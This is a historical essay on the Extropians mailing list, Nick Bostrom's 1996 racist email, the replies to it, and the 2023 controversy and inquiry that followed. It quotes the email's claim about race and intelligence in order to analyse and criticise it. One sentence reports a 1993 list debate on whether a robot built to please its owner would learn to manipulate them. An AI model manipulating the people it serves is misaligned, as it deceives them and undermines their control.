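# Old Mailing List Posts in AI Safety Controversies: Nick Bostrom's 1996 Email and the Dispute of 2023

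## The Extropians list and how its posts survived

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose work helped found the study of risks from artificial intelligence, republished and apologised for a racist email he had sent in 1996 to the Extropians list, an email discussion list for people interested in transhumanism and future technology. He explained in *Apology for an Old Email* (2023) that he had heard somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. The University of Oxford, his employer, investigated him until August 2023. Meanwhile, people in and around AI safety argued over what the email showed about Bostrom and whether anyone should have gone looking for it.

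### Who the Extropians were

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond human biological limits, for instance to live far longer or think better than any human brain allows. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) credits Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Britain to California, with first defining the word in its modern sense. More and a colleague, Tom Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) set out five principles for the movement. Most concerned growth, optimism and self-improvement, but the fifth, "spontaneous order", was political, favouring free markets and opposing central planning.

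The movement was small. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) reported that it had about 360 paid-up members and that another 500 people followed the mailing list. He found programmers, philosophy graduates and scientists, many of whom had come to the movement through cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. The institute's office was a room upstairs in More's apartment, and members met mainly on the mailing list.

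In October 1996, David McFadzean, who managed the list, reposted the welcome message sent to new subscribers (McFadzean, 1996, *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*). According to the message, the list's subjects included life extension, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology, space colonisation and "individualist, voluntary approaches" to politics. The message also warned subscribers against arguing about the basics. Anyone who came to defend socialised medicine, or dying a natural death at sixty, could expect a rebuttal and then silence. One subscriber disliked the narrow focus and complained that the list talked constantly about AI, nanotechnology and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer), and Hanson (1996) replied in *If it's not AI, Nano, or Uploading Extropians Ignore it*.

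### How the list worked

A 1990s mailing list had a single address. When a subscriber wrote to it, software on a server sent a copy to every other subscriber. Replies went to the whole list by default, so subscribers had to type in a person's address to reply privately. Some subscribers instead received a digest, a single email containing many messages. Either way, each subscriber had a copy that the sender could not take back.

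Subscribers quoted the message they were answering, usually with a ">" at the start of each quoted line, so parts of a message can survive in other people's replies even after the original is deleted. Under McFadzean's rules they were supposed to quote a couple of lines at most, but they often quoted more. *RE: Re: Crocker's Rules* (Ottley, 1999) is part of a discussion about whether people should agree not to take offence at blunt messages. It includes, below Ottley's reply, the whole message he was answering, by Kathryn Aegis, which in turn contains a passage by a third subscriber, Hal Finney.

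Hypermail was a program that turned a store of such messages into web pages, one for each message, with index pages that sorted them by author, date, subject or thread. It was in common use at the time. The index *xmcamail.9609 by subject* (1996) shows that a list hosted at the University of California, San Diego, put its messages of September 1996 on the web in the same way. Hypermail made the Extropians' old posts much more accessible, because anyone with a web browser could now read them without having subscribed or knowing someone who had.

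In his 2023 statement, Bostrom describes the list as "not moderated" and very noisy. It was unmoderated in the sense that nobody had to approve a message before it went out, but it did have rules. McFadzean's rules forbade fighting and insults and made the list administrator a judge, with an adjudicator to hear appeals. A subscriber could complain about a message after it was sent, and the administrator could remove an offender from the list.

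### From the list to AI safety

Several people who posted there went on to shape AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Bostrom remembers Anders Sandberg, Alexander Chislenko, Finney and Robin Hanson as some of the more thoughtful regulars of the mid-1990s. Sandberg was then a neuroscience student in Sweden. Hanson, later an economics professor, was already disputing one of the field's central ideas. In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, posted in September 1996, he asked why a superintelligent machine should understand itself any better than humans do, and doubted that such understanding would bring much improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was a subscriber by November 1996, when he promoted enhancing intelligence in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996). Wei Dai, a cryptographer who later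 wrote on decision theory and AI safety, was posting by 1997, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

The LessWrong post *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces a longer roster from Wikipedia, which adds the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange. A "member" in such a roster might have written daily or subscribed and never written, so the roster is weak evidence of who influenced whom. The list's discussions are better evidence. In an *Extropians Digest* from August 1993, subscribers argued over whether a robot built to keep its owner happy would learn to manipulate the owner, and whether a rule to follow orders would be any safer.

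Bostrom's career most clearly connects the list to the present. Born in Sweden in 1973, he was 23 and a student in London when he wrote the 1996 email. Early in 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, aiming for what Bostrom called a "more mature and academically respectable" transhumanism. He was still on the Extropians list in August 1999, when he signed a post, *Re: "Post-humanism": The right term?*, from the philosophy department of the London School of Economics (Bostrom 1999). He took his doctorate there in 2000, taught at Yale and moved to Oxford. His 2002 paper "Existential Risks" appeared in the journal that the World Transhumanist Association had started. It defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, and it counted a badly programmed superintelligence among the dangers.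 In 2005 he became the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which later employed Sandberg and gave Hanson an affiliation. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a machine far more capable than people could, by default, pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that people must solve the problem of controlling it before anyone builds it. The book brought the subject to technology executives and general readers. Bostrom still ran the institute in 2022.

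By then the institute had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism, both newer than the list. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good; its early projects included comparing charities by how much they achieve per pound. Longtermism, which developed largely within it, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Bostrom's work on extinction supplied one of its main arguments, that if the future could hold vastly more people than the present, even a small cut in the risk of losing it matters enormously. For years the institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, credits the list itself with much influence on effective altruism. It is easy to document that some people took part in both, but much harder to tell how much of the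 later movement's thinking came from the list and how much those people worked out afterwards.

### Private until July 1996

The list was private for its first five years. Finney (1996), in *Re: The Extropian Principles*, recalled joining in August 1991, which he thought was near the list's beginning. The Extropy Institute reminded readers in the header of *Extropians Digest V93 #0394* (1993) that "messages must not be forwarded without their author's permission".

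In August 1996 a subscriber, Tim Freeman, wondered about the reasons for that policy. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, suggested that it let people speak their minds with some confidence that their views would not get back to their employers. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, confirmed that this had been a consideration. Freeman had also pointed out that an anonymous remailer, a service that strips the sender's identity from a message before passing it on, gave better protection than trusting every subscriber to be discreet. More agreed, and gave that as one reason for the change of policy. The organisers had therefore considered this risk and decided to leave each writer to deal with it.

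On 25 July 1996 the list moved to a new server under McFadzean's management, and More told subscribers that posts were now appearing on the archive. On 2 August Freeman passed on the archive's web address and reported that it worked. The next day More wrote, "The list has always been private, but now it's not." In the welcome message, McFadzean told subscribers that others might forward their posts and that the posts would go into a public archive.

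One later account gives a different date. Burch, a director of the institute, wrote in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* (1998) that the list had changed its software and dropped its subscription fee a little over three years earlier, in about the middle of 1995. He may have misremembered, or the fee may have ended before the privacy rule did. The 1996 messages are better evidence of when the archive opened, because they were written within two weeks of the event.

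Bostrom sent the 1996 email on 24 August, thirty days after the archive opened. By then, at least three messages had told subscribers about the archive, but it is unknown whether he read any of them. McFadzean's repost of the forwarding rule dates from October, six weeks too late to prove what Bostrom saw when he joined. However, the old promise of confidentiality no longer applied when he wrote the email.

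Hanson (1996), in *Old Extropians Archives*, proposed that one volunteer collect the earlier posts from subscribers' private files and then run a program to delete the messages, and the quotations, of anyone who had not consented. More (1996), in *Re: Old Extropians Archives*, supported the plan and said he had almost all the old posts, mostly on floppy disks. On 23 August, the day before the 1996 email, More (1996), in *Extropians list archives*, was still offering his files to anyone willing to write to the posters for permission. Little seems to have come of the plan. Three years later, Yudkowsky believed that nobody had kept the posts from the first five years, and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax and said he had practically all of them.

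Some of that private material is now public. The website diyhpl.us holds digests from July and August 1993. The August digest is a copy sent to More's university address, and it is in a folder named "raided-mailing-list-archives". The name suggests that whoever put it there did not ask each author for consent, but this is weak evidence, and the name may be a joke.

### The surviving copies

The public posts survive in more than one place. Diyhpl.us hosts one set as web pages in monthly folders. The footers show that a program called Hypermail generated the pages for August 1996 at 2.35 in the afternoon on 1 November 2002, and those for late September 1999 half an hour later, so somebody evidently ran it over years of stored mail in one go. Wei Dai hosts a separate copy, filed by quarter.

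The 2002 pages give US Mountain time, while Dai's copy keeps the time zone that the sender's computer reported. This difference matters to anyone checking how quickly one message followed another. London is seven hours ahead of Mountain time in August, so a message sent from London before 7 a.m. carries the previous day's date on the 2002 pages. Some dates are wrong in any time zone. The *Extropians* index for August 2000 runs from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because a few subscribers had set their clocks wrong.

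Message numbers give a rough idea of the list's size. More's post of 23 August 1996 is number 453. A repost of the rules in April 1997, headed *Meta: Remember The Faqs*, is number 9,463, and Ottley's message of 28 September 1999 is number 45,072. If the numbering is continuous, subscribers sent about 44,600 messages between More's post and Ottley's, or 39 a day. The first month averaged only about 16 a day, which could mean a slow start on the new server or gaps in the archive. Traffic had varied widely in the private years. One of the Extropy Institute's digests from July 1993 lists more than 20 messages, nearly all written within a day. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded a count of only 24 messages from 21 people between 23 May and 3 June, and remarked on how quiet the list had become.

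A later count fits the estimate well. The *interactive version*, a searchable website built with the AI model Claude, reports 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 a day. Some messages are probably missing, since The Awl's *The Origin of Tech Species* reports that the list survives only in partial dumps, with no complete archive anywhere. To find everything one person wrote on the 2002 pages, a reader has to open the author index of each monthly folder, while the newer site can show all of an author's messages together.

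## The August 1996 thread, message by message

Bostrom wrote the 1996 email during an argument about publicity. That August, Extropians were defending their ideas to a general audience in BrainTennis, a debate feature on HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine. One subscriber, David Musick, told readers that the Extropians were just letting them know what was coming. He wrote that people could keep their limitations if they wished, but "ultimately, they will cost you your existence".

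Douglas Houts, another subscriber, complained on 20 August that Musick's wording sounded very threatening. He thought it would scare the "luddites and conservatives" and harden them against the movement, when a tactful approach might win some of them over. The Extropy Institute's president, Max More, agreed the same day. He said he understood what Musick meant, but the wording would "certainly cause mental barriers to go up". He had read the HotWired threads that morning and found the reactions he would have predicted, including the charge that the Extropians were a cult. He was due to join a live debate there that Friday.

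On 21 August, in *Re: My offensive post to the Thread in BrainTennis*, Musick (1996) accepted that his post was offensive and defended the offence as a method. He said he had done it on purpose and had expected the abuse he got. He argued that offence puts up readers' mental barriers but also makes them care, look for flaws and say what is really bothering them. The writer then answers those concerns in gentler posts, which Musick called "talking them down". He said his father had often done this to him and that it worked. He did not think the method could make people believe anything they found irrational, and he warned that offending people and leaving them offended would achieve nothing.

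On 22 August, the next day, he began a new thread with a milder version. In *Offending People's Minds*, Musick (1996) explained that by offending people he meant stating an idea bluntly, "with no sugar coating", so that readers who found it ludicrous or frightening would feel an "intellectual offense" and start arguing with it. He did not mean insulting them or ridiculing their beliefs. He wanted "a world of thinkers, not a world of believers". He also advised against triggering people's emotional defences too much, while admitting that there was no clear line between emotional and intellectual offence. This advice is hard to reconcile with his 21 August post, which said the method worked because it engaged people's emotions.

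Neither post mentions race. Musick's provocation was about what would happen to people who refused to enhance themselves. Bostrom supplied the racial example.

### The 1996 email

The email is a reply to Musick and opens with his name. Bostrom wrote that he had "always liked the uncompromisingly objective way of thinking and speaking". He added, "the more counterintuitive and repugnant a formulation, the more it appeals to me", provided it was "logically correct".

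As an example, Bostrom gave "Blacks are more stupid than whites" and wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. The example does not fit the condition he had just set. Logic can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but comparing two populations requires evidence, and a person can reason flawlessly and still reach a false conclusion.

Bostrom then wrote that he had recently begun to doubt that such talk would work with most people, because they would take him for a "racist". He put the word in quotation marks and defined it as someone who disliked black people and thought it fair to treat them badly. He said that he did neither. By that definition, someone who believes black people are less intelligent is not a racist so long as he wishes them no harm. One commenter in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* (2023), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum,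 replied that racism can take forms other than hatred and that the belief itself is racist.

Bostrom then explained the sentence. Based on what he had read, he thought black people probably had a lower average IQ than "mankind in general", and that IQ was "highly correlated" with what people normally mean by smart and stupid. This claim is weaker than the original sentence because it is about averages, whereas a reader could easily take the sentence to describe every black person. It also compares black people with all of humanity instead of with whites, and he called it "probable" instead of "true".

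The gloss gives no cause for the difference. Émile Torres, a former longtermist turned critic of the movement, overlooked this in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023). According to Torres, the email expressed the view that black people are less intelligent than whites "for genetic reasons". Bostrom did not mention genes in it. Psychologists in 1996 had not settled the causes of the gap in average test scores, and a person can believe in the gap and attribute it to poverty or bad schools. The email does not show which explanation Bostrom favoured, or whether he had one.

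He added, "I may be wrong about the facts", but said that was what the sentence meant to him. He was hedging his claim about IQ, not his choice of words, and he did not say what he had read. Five days earlier, in *Re: >H Dilettantism* (">H" stands for "transhuman"), Bostrom had quoted his own complaint about people on such lists who made "very strong claims" without even a first degree in the subject. He was teasing himself, and he answered that a mailing list was not an academic journal. Still, the complaint applies fairly well to his unsourced claim about race and intelligence.

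After the hedge, Bostrom wrote that to most people the sentence seemed to be "synonymous with" another one, which he wrote out as a declaration of hatred for black people, with the slur in full and four exclamation marks. In philosophers' terms, he was mentioning the slur rather than using it, as part of something other people would wrongly hear him say. He could have made the point without the slur by writing that people would think he hated black people, and he had come close to writing that a few lines before.

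Bostrom ended by advising Musick. He wrote that he and "many other persons on this list" would appreciate "unabashed objectivity", but that it might be a less effective strategy with some of the people "out there". He told Musick it was "laudable if you accustom people to the offensiveness of truth", but that he should be prepared for "some personal damage". He signed the message Niklas Bostrom.

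One commenter in the Forum thread thought it partly mitigating that Bostrom was "being edgy when arguing that we shouldn't be edgy". That is only partly right. Bostrom did warn Musick that bluntness could backfire, but he also praised it, and the only harm he mentioned was to the speaker. He wrote nothing about how the sentence might affect a black reader. Although he had just allowed that he might have the facts wrong, he referred to "truth" in his last sentence. Truthdig's extract from the email omits that sentence, which counts against the commenter's reading, and the opening lines, which show that Bostrom was answering Musick.

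### The replies

Sarah Marr answered both men, in two messages that the archive dates one second apart. She told Musick that people who can take a blunt remark as an intellectual challenge would have listened to a sound argument anyway, so there is no need to offend them. Everyone else, she argued, will react emotionally and stop listening. She allowed that offence might prompt a small group in between to think, but she thought that clear and inoffensive argument could persuade them too, and that the damage done elsewhere would outweigh the gain. She preferred to give people just enough information to make them curious.

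Marr's reply to Bostrom challenged the word "objective". She asked how anyone could speak in an uncompromisingly objective way while intending to cause repugnance, which is a feeling. She called "stupid" "a highly emotive word" and said it was naive to think people would ever interpret a statement containing it objectively. She thought a statement's objectivity depended as much on how the speaker put it as on what it claimed. She therefore replied "Of course" to Bostrom's report that most people heard hatred in the sentence.

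Marr also thought he had underestimated the potential harm. She wrote that it went beyond personal damage to "possible collateral damage to Extropianism as a whole". She was referring to Musick's post on HotWired, where outsiders could read it. She did not suggest that Bostrom's email, which had gone to the list, might one day become public too.

Fred Moulton, in a shorter reply, declined to comment on whether it was laudable to accustom people to offensive truths. He objected to the example, saying that offering the sentence as a "truth" was "at best confusing". He suggested that anyone who wanted to practise on offensive truths might pick more rigorous and less ambiguous examples about themselves. He attributed the words to "someone" rather than naming Bostrom.

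Neither of them called the email racist or disputed the claim about average IQ, though Moulton came close when he put "truth" in quotation marks. They treated the sentence mainly as a failure of communication. Neither welcomed it, although Bostrom had predicted that many people on the list would. Two replies cannot show what several hundred subscribers thought. Some may have agreed and kept quiet, and others may have found the email repellent and deleted it.

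### Bostrom's later messages

Bostrom kept arguing for another week, and parts of four more messages survive. Marr quoted one of them on 25 August. In it, Bostrom answered "Exactly" to her remark that "stupid" was a highly emotive word, but added that its emotive connotation "might wear off" if people used the word as if it were not emotive.

Marr doubted that usage alone could do this. She pointed out that gay people had reclaimed "queer" by using it for themselves. "Stupid" might likewise stop being hurtful if people who considered themselves stupid adopted the word, but other people could not do it for them. However carefully other people qualified their statements, they would sound like someone who begins a sentence with "I'm not homophobic but".

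On 26 August Bostrom granted that the word might be a hard case. In the passage that Marr later quoted, he suggested that there was "more room for optimism" about the sentence as a whole, because an educator might hope to teach many people the difference between it and the declaration of hatred. Marr replied on 28 August that she saw no reason why an educator would hope for that. As long as "stupid" was an insult, she argued, it was perfectly reasonable to connect the two. She thought the word would become neutral only if a "league of stupid people" set out to reclaim it, which she considered highly unlikely.

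About half an hour after that message to Marr, Bostrom answered another subscriber, Sunah Cherwin, who had pointed out that a writer can choose precisely the right word. He raised an objection to his own position, asking why he should insist on provocative terms when there is "a dry technical vocabulary". He answered that emotionally loaded words were taking the place of arguments in public and private debate, and that he would hate to pay tribute to that practice "by giving up the most expressive part of my language". This fits poorly with the 1996 email, in which he had admired blunt wording for its objectivity. Marr had objected at the start that wording could not be both objective and expressive.

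Bostrom's message of 30 August survives in a reply by Eric Watt Forste. He was probably answering Marr, who had argued two days earlier that any group will feel insulted when someone calls it stupid. Bostrom asked his correspondent to imagine a group of the two of them and every human with an IQ below 85. "We admit that this group is stupid", he wrote, but he said neither of them would feel worse for belonging to it. He also wondered whether his correspondent had read the sentence as a claim about all black people.

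The example shows that a low average need not reflect on each member of a group, but it works because Bostrom invented the group. Nobody had grown up being treated as a member of it, and no employer or school had turned anyone away for belonging to it. Marr's point was about how real people hear an insult to a group that they and others already identify them with.

Forste replied on 31 August that Bostrom's question about "all" was exactly the issue. He said that a writer who insists on phrases he knows people will easily misunderstand will get into trouble. Forste did not object to the aim of freeing statistical claims about human psychology from their emotional baggage. But he thought anyone sincere about it would have to speak "very, very carefully at all times", or hostile misunderstanding would overwhelm the effort. The misunderstanding would hardly be deliberate, he added, and the Extropians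 had seen it happen repeatedly. He doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

These messages make it harder to read the 1996 email as a plea for tact. In the email, Bostrom at least began to doubt that provocation worked, but when others agreed and gave reasons for that doubt, he argued against it.

### Wrong dates and missing names

The archive's 2002 web pages show only a date above the 1996 email, with no sender's name. The name is also missing from Bostrom's post of 19 August and his answer to Cherwin. When Forste quoted him, the line introducing the quotation gave only an address at the London School of Economics, so perhaps Bostrom's mail program sent no name for the archive to display. Anyone searching the archive's author index for his name might therefore miss some of his posts.

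There is no real doubt that Bostrom wrote the email. He signed it, and Marr named him when she quoted it. Torres wrote to everyone in the thread to rule out tampering, and according to Truthdig one of them confirmed that the words were Bostrom's. Bostrom then acknowledged the email in his 2023 statement.

The dates are less reliable. Converted from US Mountain time to Greenwich Mean Time (GMT), they put two of the replies before the email itself:

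| Message | Date and time (GMT) |
|---|---|
| Marr's reply to the 1996 email | 23 August, 20:44 |
| Moulton's reply to the 1996 email | 24 August, 05:31 |
| The 1996 email | 24 August, 15:53 |
| Bostrom's answer to Marr, as she quoted it | 25 August, 14:23 |
| Marr's reply to that answer | 25 August, 15:37 |

Marr's reply is dated 19 hours before Bostrom's email, so at least one of the dates must be wrong. Her clock might have been slow, but Moulton's reply is also dated more than ten hours before the email, and it is unlikely that both of their clocks were slow. Bostrom's email is more probably dated too late. If his computer was a day ahead, he sent the email on the afternoon of 23 August and Marr replied about five hours later. When she quoted him, she gave the time of his message as 15:53 on 24 August, the same as on the archive's page, so the error must already have been in the email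 when it reached her. Wrong clocks were not unusual on this list, as the dates in the August 2000 index show.

When Marr quoted Bostrom's message on 25 August, she gave its year as 1995 and spelled his name "Nilas Bostrum". The misspelling suggests that she typed the line by hand, in which case the wrong year is probably another slip.

### Did he apologise within 24 hours?

In the 2023 statement, Bostrom wrote that he had "immediately apologized for writing it at the time, within 24 hours". If the archive's dates are right, the message that Marr quoted on 25 August came 22 and a half hours after the email, and it is the only message from Bostrom known to fall within those 24 hours.

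In the two sentences that Marr quoted, Bostrom defends the use of "stupid" and does not apologise. But she quoted only what she wanted to answer, following the list's rules, and he may have apologised elsewhere in the same message, in a separate post, or privately.

Even the gap of 22 and a half hours is uncertain. If the email's date was a day late but the later message's date was correct, the gap was nearly two days, and an apology in that message would have missed the limit. If both dates were a day late, the gap is unchanged. The other dates in the thread don't show which case is correct.

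The rest of the exchange gives some reason to doubt that Bostrom apologised at the time. When he returned to the subject on 26 August, he referred to the two examples in his "original posting" and, in the part that survives, showed no regret for them. Neither Marr nor Forste mentioned an apology in their later replies, though it would have been natural to do so. This is only moderate evidence, because he could have apologised for the slur and still defended the sentence, which is what the later messages are about. On 26 August he did cut the declaration of hatred short before the slur, but he also cut the other example short, so he may have been saving space.

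Nothing published in 2023 supplies the missing 1996 apology. In the passage of its findings that Bostrom added to his statement, the Oxford inquiry calls his January 2023 apology sincere and does not mention one from 1996. People argued for days in the long Forum thread over whether he was sorry, but nobody posted the earlier apology or linked to it.

Searches for the words that Marr quoted find only her reply. Search engines often miss old mailing-list pages, so the full message may still be among the 2002 pages for August 1996 or in Wei Dai's separate copy of the list. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* also links to a file of the raw data and to the searchable site. These copies still need to be checked for the message. Until someone finds it, the only support for Bostrom's claim is his own word.

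## From the discovery of the email to the closing of Bostrom's institute

Torres found the 1996 email in 2022 while writing a series of articles for Truthdig on longtermism and eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's inherited traits. Torres had been a longtermist until about 2019 and knew some of the people involved. In Truthdig, Torres recalls finding the email by chance. Torres asked the thread's participants to confirm it, but only one did. Torres does not name this participant or say whether the participant still had the message or was relying on memory after 26 years.

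Torres also wrote to Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, whom Torres knew from conferences on existential risk. Sandberg thought the email was probably authentic, and Torres believes he then told Bostrom about it. Bostrom may not have heard from Torres directly, and he did not name the person searching the archive in his 2023 statement. If Torres is right about Sandberg, Torres's attempt to check the email gave Bostrom the chance to publish it first.

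Bostrom wrote that he wanted to "get ahead of" people who would quote the worst of his old posts in smear campaigns. Torres says the article they were drafting mentioned the email only briefly, as background to Bostrom's later work. Torres thinks Bostrom's 2023 statement drew more attention to longtermism than anything they might have published about the email. That may be true, but a racist message by a famous Oxford philosopher would probably have made the news no matter who published it.

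### January 2023

Bostrom dated his statement 9 January. He does not use Twitter, so Sandberg posted a link for him. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history by the journalist Tom Ough, also dates the link to 9 January, but the Forum post *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* dates Sandberg's thread to 11 January. The later date is more likely, because the post gives separate dates for the statement and the link, while Ough gives only one, and much of the reaction began on 12 January. If so, the statement was on Bostrom's website for two days before most people heard of it. Sandberg wrote that the email did not represent the man he had known for 25 years, and that standards of offensiveness had changed since 1996.

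The Daily Beast marked its early report, *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email*, "exclusive", although Bostrom had published the email himself. Its reporters had obtained a comment from Oxford, which was already investigating. On 12 January, Vice published *Prominent AI Philosopher and 'Father' of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (Gault and Pearson, 2023), which connected the email with Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. That paper had listed "dysgenic" pressures, a supposed decline in inherited traits, among the dangers. Bostrom did not respond to Vice.

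Some of the coverage was careless. Bostrom had republished one email from a public archive, but The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, reported that Oxford was investigating him after "his leaking of emails".

Torres's article appeared about two weeks after the statement. Torres opened with the email and argued that it was part of a wider pattern of racism and eugenics among longtermists.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism's statement

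On 12 January the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement, published a four-sentence statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (Hashim, 2023). In it, the charity called the belief that "all people count equally" the core of effective altruism. It condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" and rejected both the racist language and the "callous discussion" of ideas that had harmed black people.

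Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied the next morning that he had rarely felt so badly represented. He could not tell whether the Centre was condemning the 1996 email or the 2023 statement, and it had linked to neither. He thought the views in the 2023 statement "quite reasonable" and suspected that the Centre was being vague on purpose to avoid defending or rejecting them. He also objected to an organisation claiming to have beliefs, and argued that people at the Centre who wanted to take a position should do so under their own names.

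Habryka objected at greatest length to the opening sentence. He denied that effective altruists are committed to counting everyone equally. To compare health programmes, they often use quality-adjusted life years, a measure in which one year of full health counts as one unit. By that measure, saving a young person usually does more good than saving an old one. Habryka himself valued people about equally, but only because he thought their minds differed too little to justify anything else. If some populations turned out to differ greatly in morally relevant ways, he argued, effective altruists would have no deep principle that ruled out uncomfortable conclusions.

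Another commenter, Amber Dawn, took the phrase to mean that one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. On this reading, a young person's wellbeing does not matter more, but the young person has more of it to lose. The principle rules out a nationalist's preference for a small benefit to British people over a large one to foreigners.

Habryka answered that humans evolved gradually from other apes, with no clean line between them. He argued that anyone who gives an ape less moral weight than a human should expect genetic differences among living people to matter a little too. He thought these differences would be small and would not match racist stereotypes. This argument does not refute Dawn's principle, because a person can believe that a fish suffers less than a human and still give equal weight to equal amounts of suffering. It also has little to do with the 1996 email,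 which was about IQ, because people with low test scores do not feel less pain from an injury.

Both positions had plenty of support. In a saved copy of the thread, Habryka's comment has a score of 177 from readers' votes, and Dawn's reply has 187. The Centre for Effective Altruism's original post has a score of only 5, so the votes against it nearly cancelled out the votes in favour. It drew 155 comments, some of which were more about loyalty than philosophy. One commenter accused the Centre of "publicly knifing" a long-term colleague. Another replied that keeping quiet would have put a leader's comfort ahead of everyone else's safety.

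Hashim answered the critics on 20 January. He had drafted the statement as a short quotation for journalists, and now said that posting it on the Forum in that form was a mistake. He confirmed that it was about the 1996 email and agreed that a link would have made this clearer. He had meant the sentence about equality as Dawn had read it. He had feared that people would read the email and conclude that effective altruism was racist, and had not intended to imply that Bostrom disagreed with the sentence. Hashim apologised for the "sloppy" wording. The Centre revised an essay on its principles to describe most of them as hypotheses open to revision.

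Hashim did not withdraw the condemnation of the email, and he was glad that the Centre had said something. Two months later, a Forum commenter cited his correction as a sign that the affair had done little to deter collaborators. The correction is poor evidence of this, because Hashim was apologising to readers for how he had written the statement.

### The Oxford inquiry

The University of Oxford told The Daily Beast that it and its Faculty of Philosophy were investigating, and in the same sentence condemned Bostrom's views "in the strongest terms possible". The faculty's board posted a paragraph on its website on 13 January, which Cherwell's *Philosophy don apologises for racist email* reproduced. The board wrote that it did not moderate its members' opinions because it was committed to academic freedom, but that there was "no room for hate speech". It rejected the views in the email "and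 their recent apology".

The university could condemn the email without an inquiry, because Bostrom had admitted writing it and had repudiated it. But the board also condemned his apology. This meant rejecting views he had expressed that week, before the inquiry had reached any conclusion about what he believed.

The chair of the board sent the same paragraph to all philosophy students, told them where to find support and promised a meeting on racial equity. One black philosophy student told the student newspaper Cherwell that it terrified her that someone who could have taught her would "casually suggest that my race makes me less intelligent". She felt the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students. Another said the affair had tainted her time at Oxford.

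While it investigated, the university suspended Bostrom and, according to Ough, forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. His staff wanted to know what would happen to them, but the university would not discuss it because it was a matter for the director, so they had nobody to ask for about seven months.

The inquiry ended on 10 August 2023. Bostrom later added an extract from the outcome to his statement. In it, Oxford told him that it did not consider him a racist or think he held racist views, that it considered his January apology sincere, and that it was encouraged that he had begun "a journey of deep and meaningful reflection". After the inquiry, he returned to his official duties.

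It is unclear whether Oxford ever published or confirmed this finding. Ough attributes the same words to a representative of the university but does not cite an Oxford document, so he may have taken them from Bostrom's website. The quotation is probably genuine, because Bostrom worked for Oxford for another eight months and the university would have had good reason to object if he had invented it. But he chose the extract, and an ellipsis shows that he left something out. The missing part could be a formality, a criticism or a condition of his return.

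The extract also gives no reasons for the finding, and does not mention what evidence the investigators examined or whether they read the rest of the 1996 thread. They judged what Bostrom believed in 2023, not what he believed when he wrote the email at 23. The finding is therefore consistent with the university's condemnation of the email in January. It is harder to reconcile with the board's rejection of views in the apology, unless the board objected to something there that the investigators did not consider racist.

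### The institute's decline before the email

The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, eight months after the inquiry ended. It had been in trouble with its faculty for years. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run it in the first half of the 2010s, recalled that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The timing is therefore weak evidence that the email caused the closure.

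Many of the quarrels were petty. The faculty reprimanded the institute's staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. The faculty once had to pay the monthly charges for a SIM card that the institute had bought for a guest and failed to cancel. The staff had complaints too. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. An administrator jokingly made 308 emails a unit of work called "the Oxford".

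According to Ough, the institute had also become larger than the faculty that housed it. At its peak, just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff, most of whom were not philosophers. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million, and the donation behind that grant was then the largest in the faculty's history. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

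In 2019 the institute's staff held a brainstorming session on what might destroy it. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a later and longer version of Ough's history, cites a participant who said that many people suggested some form of "administrative headwinds". Some specifically predicted a hiring freeze.

The faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. The institute was unusually vulnerable to a hiring freeze because it employed researchers on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, extended only about 30% of them. Without new hires, it would shrink even if the faculty took no further action. The faculty sometimes allowed exceptions, but much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left in 2021 and became an independent organisation.

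Relations at the top also worsened. The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press the university's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with Oxford. Someone passed the letter to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant, but told Ough that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

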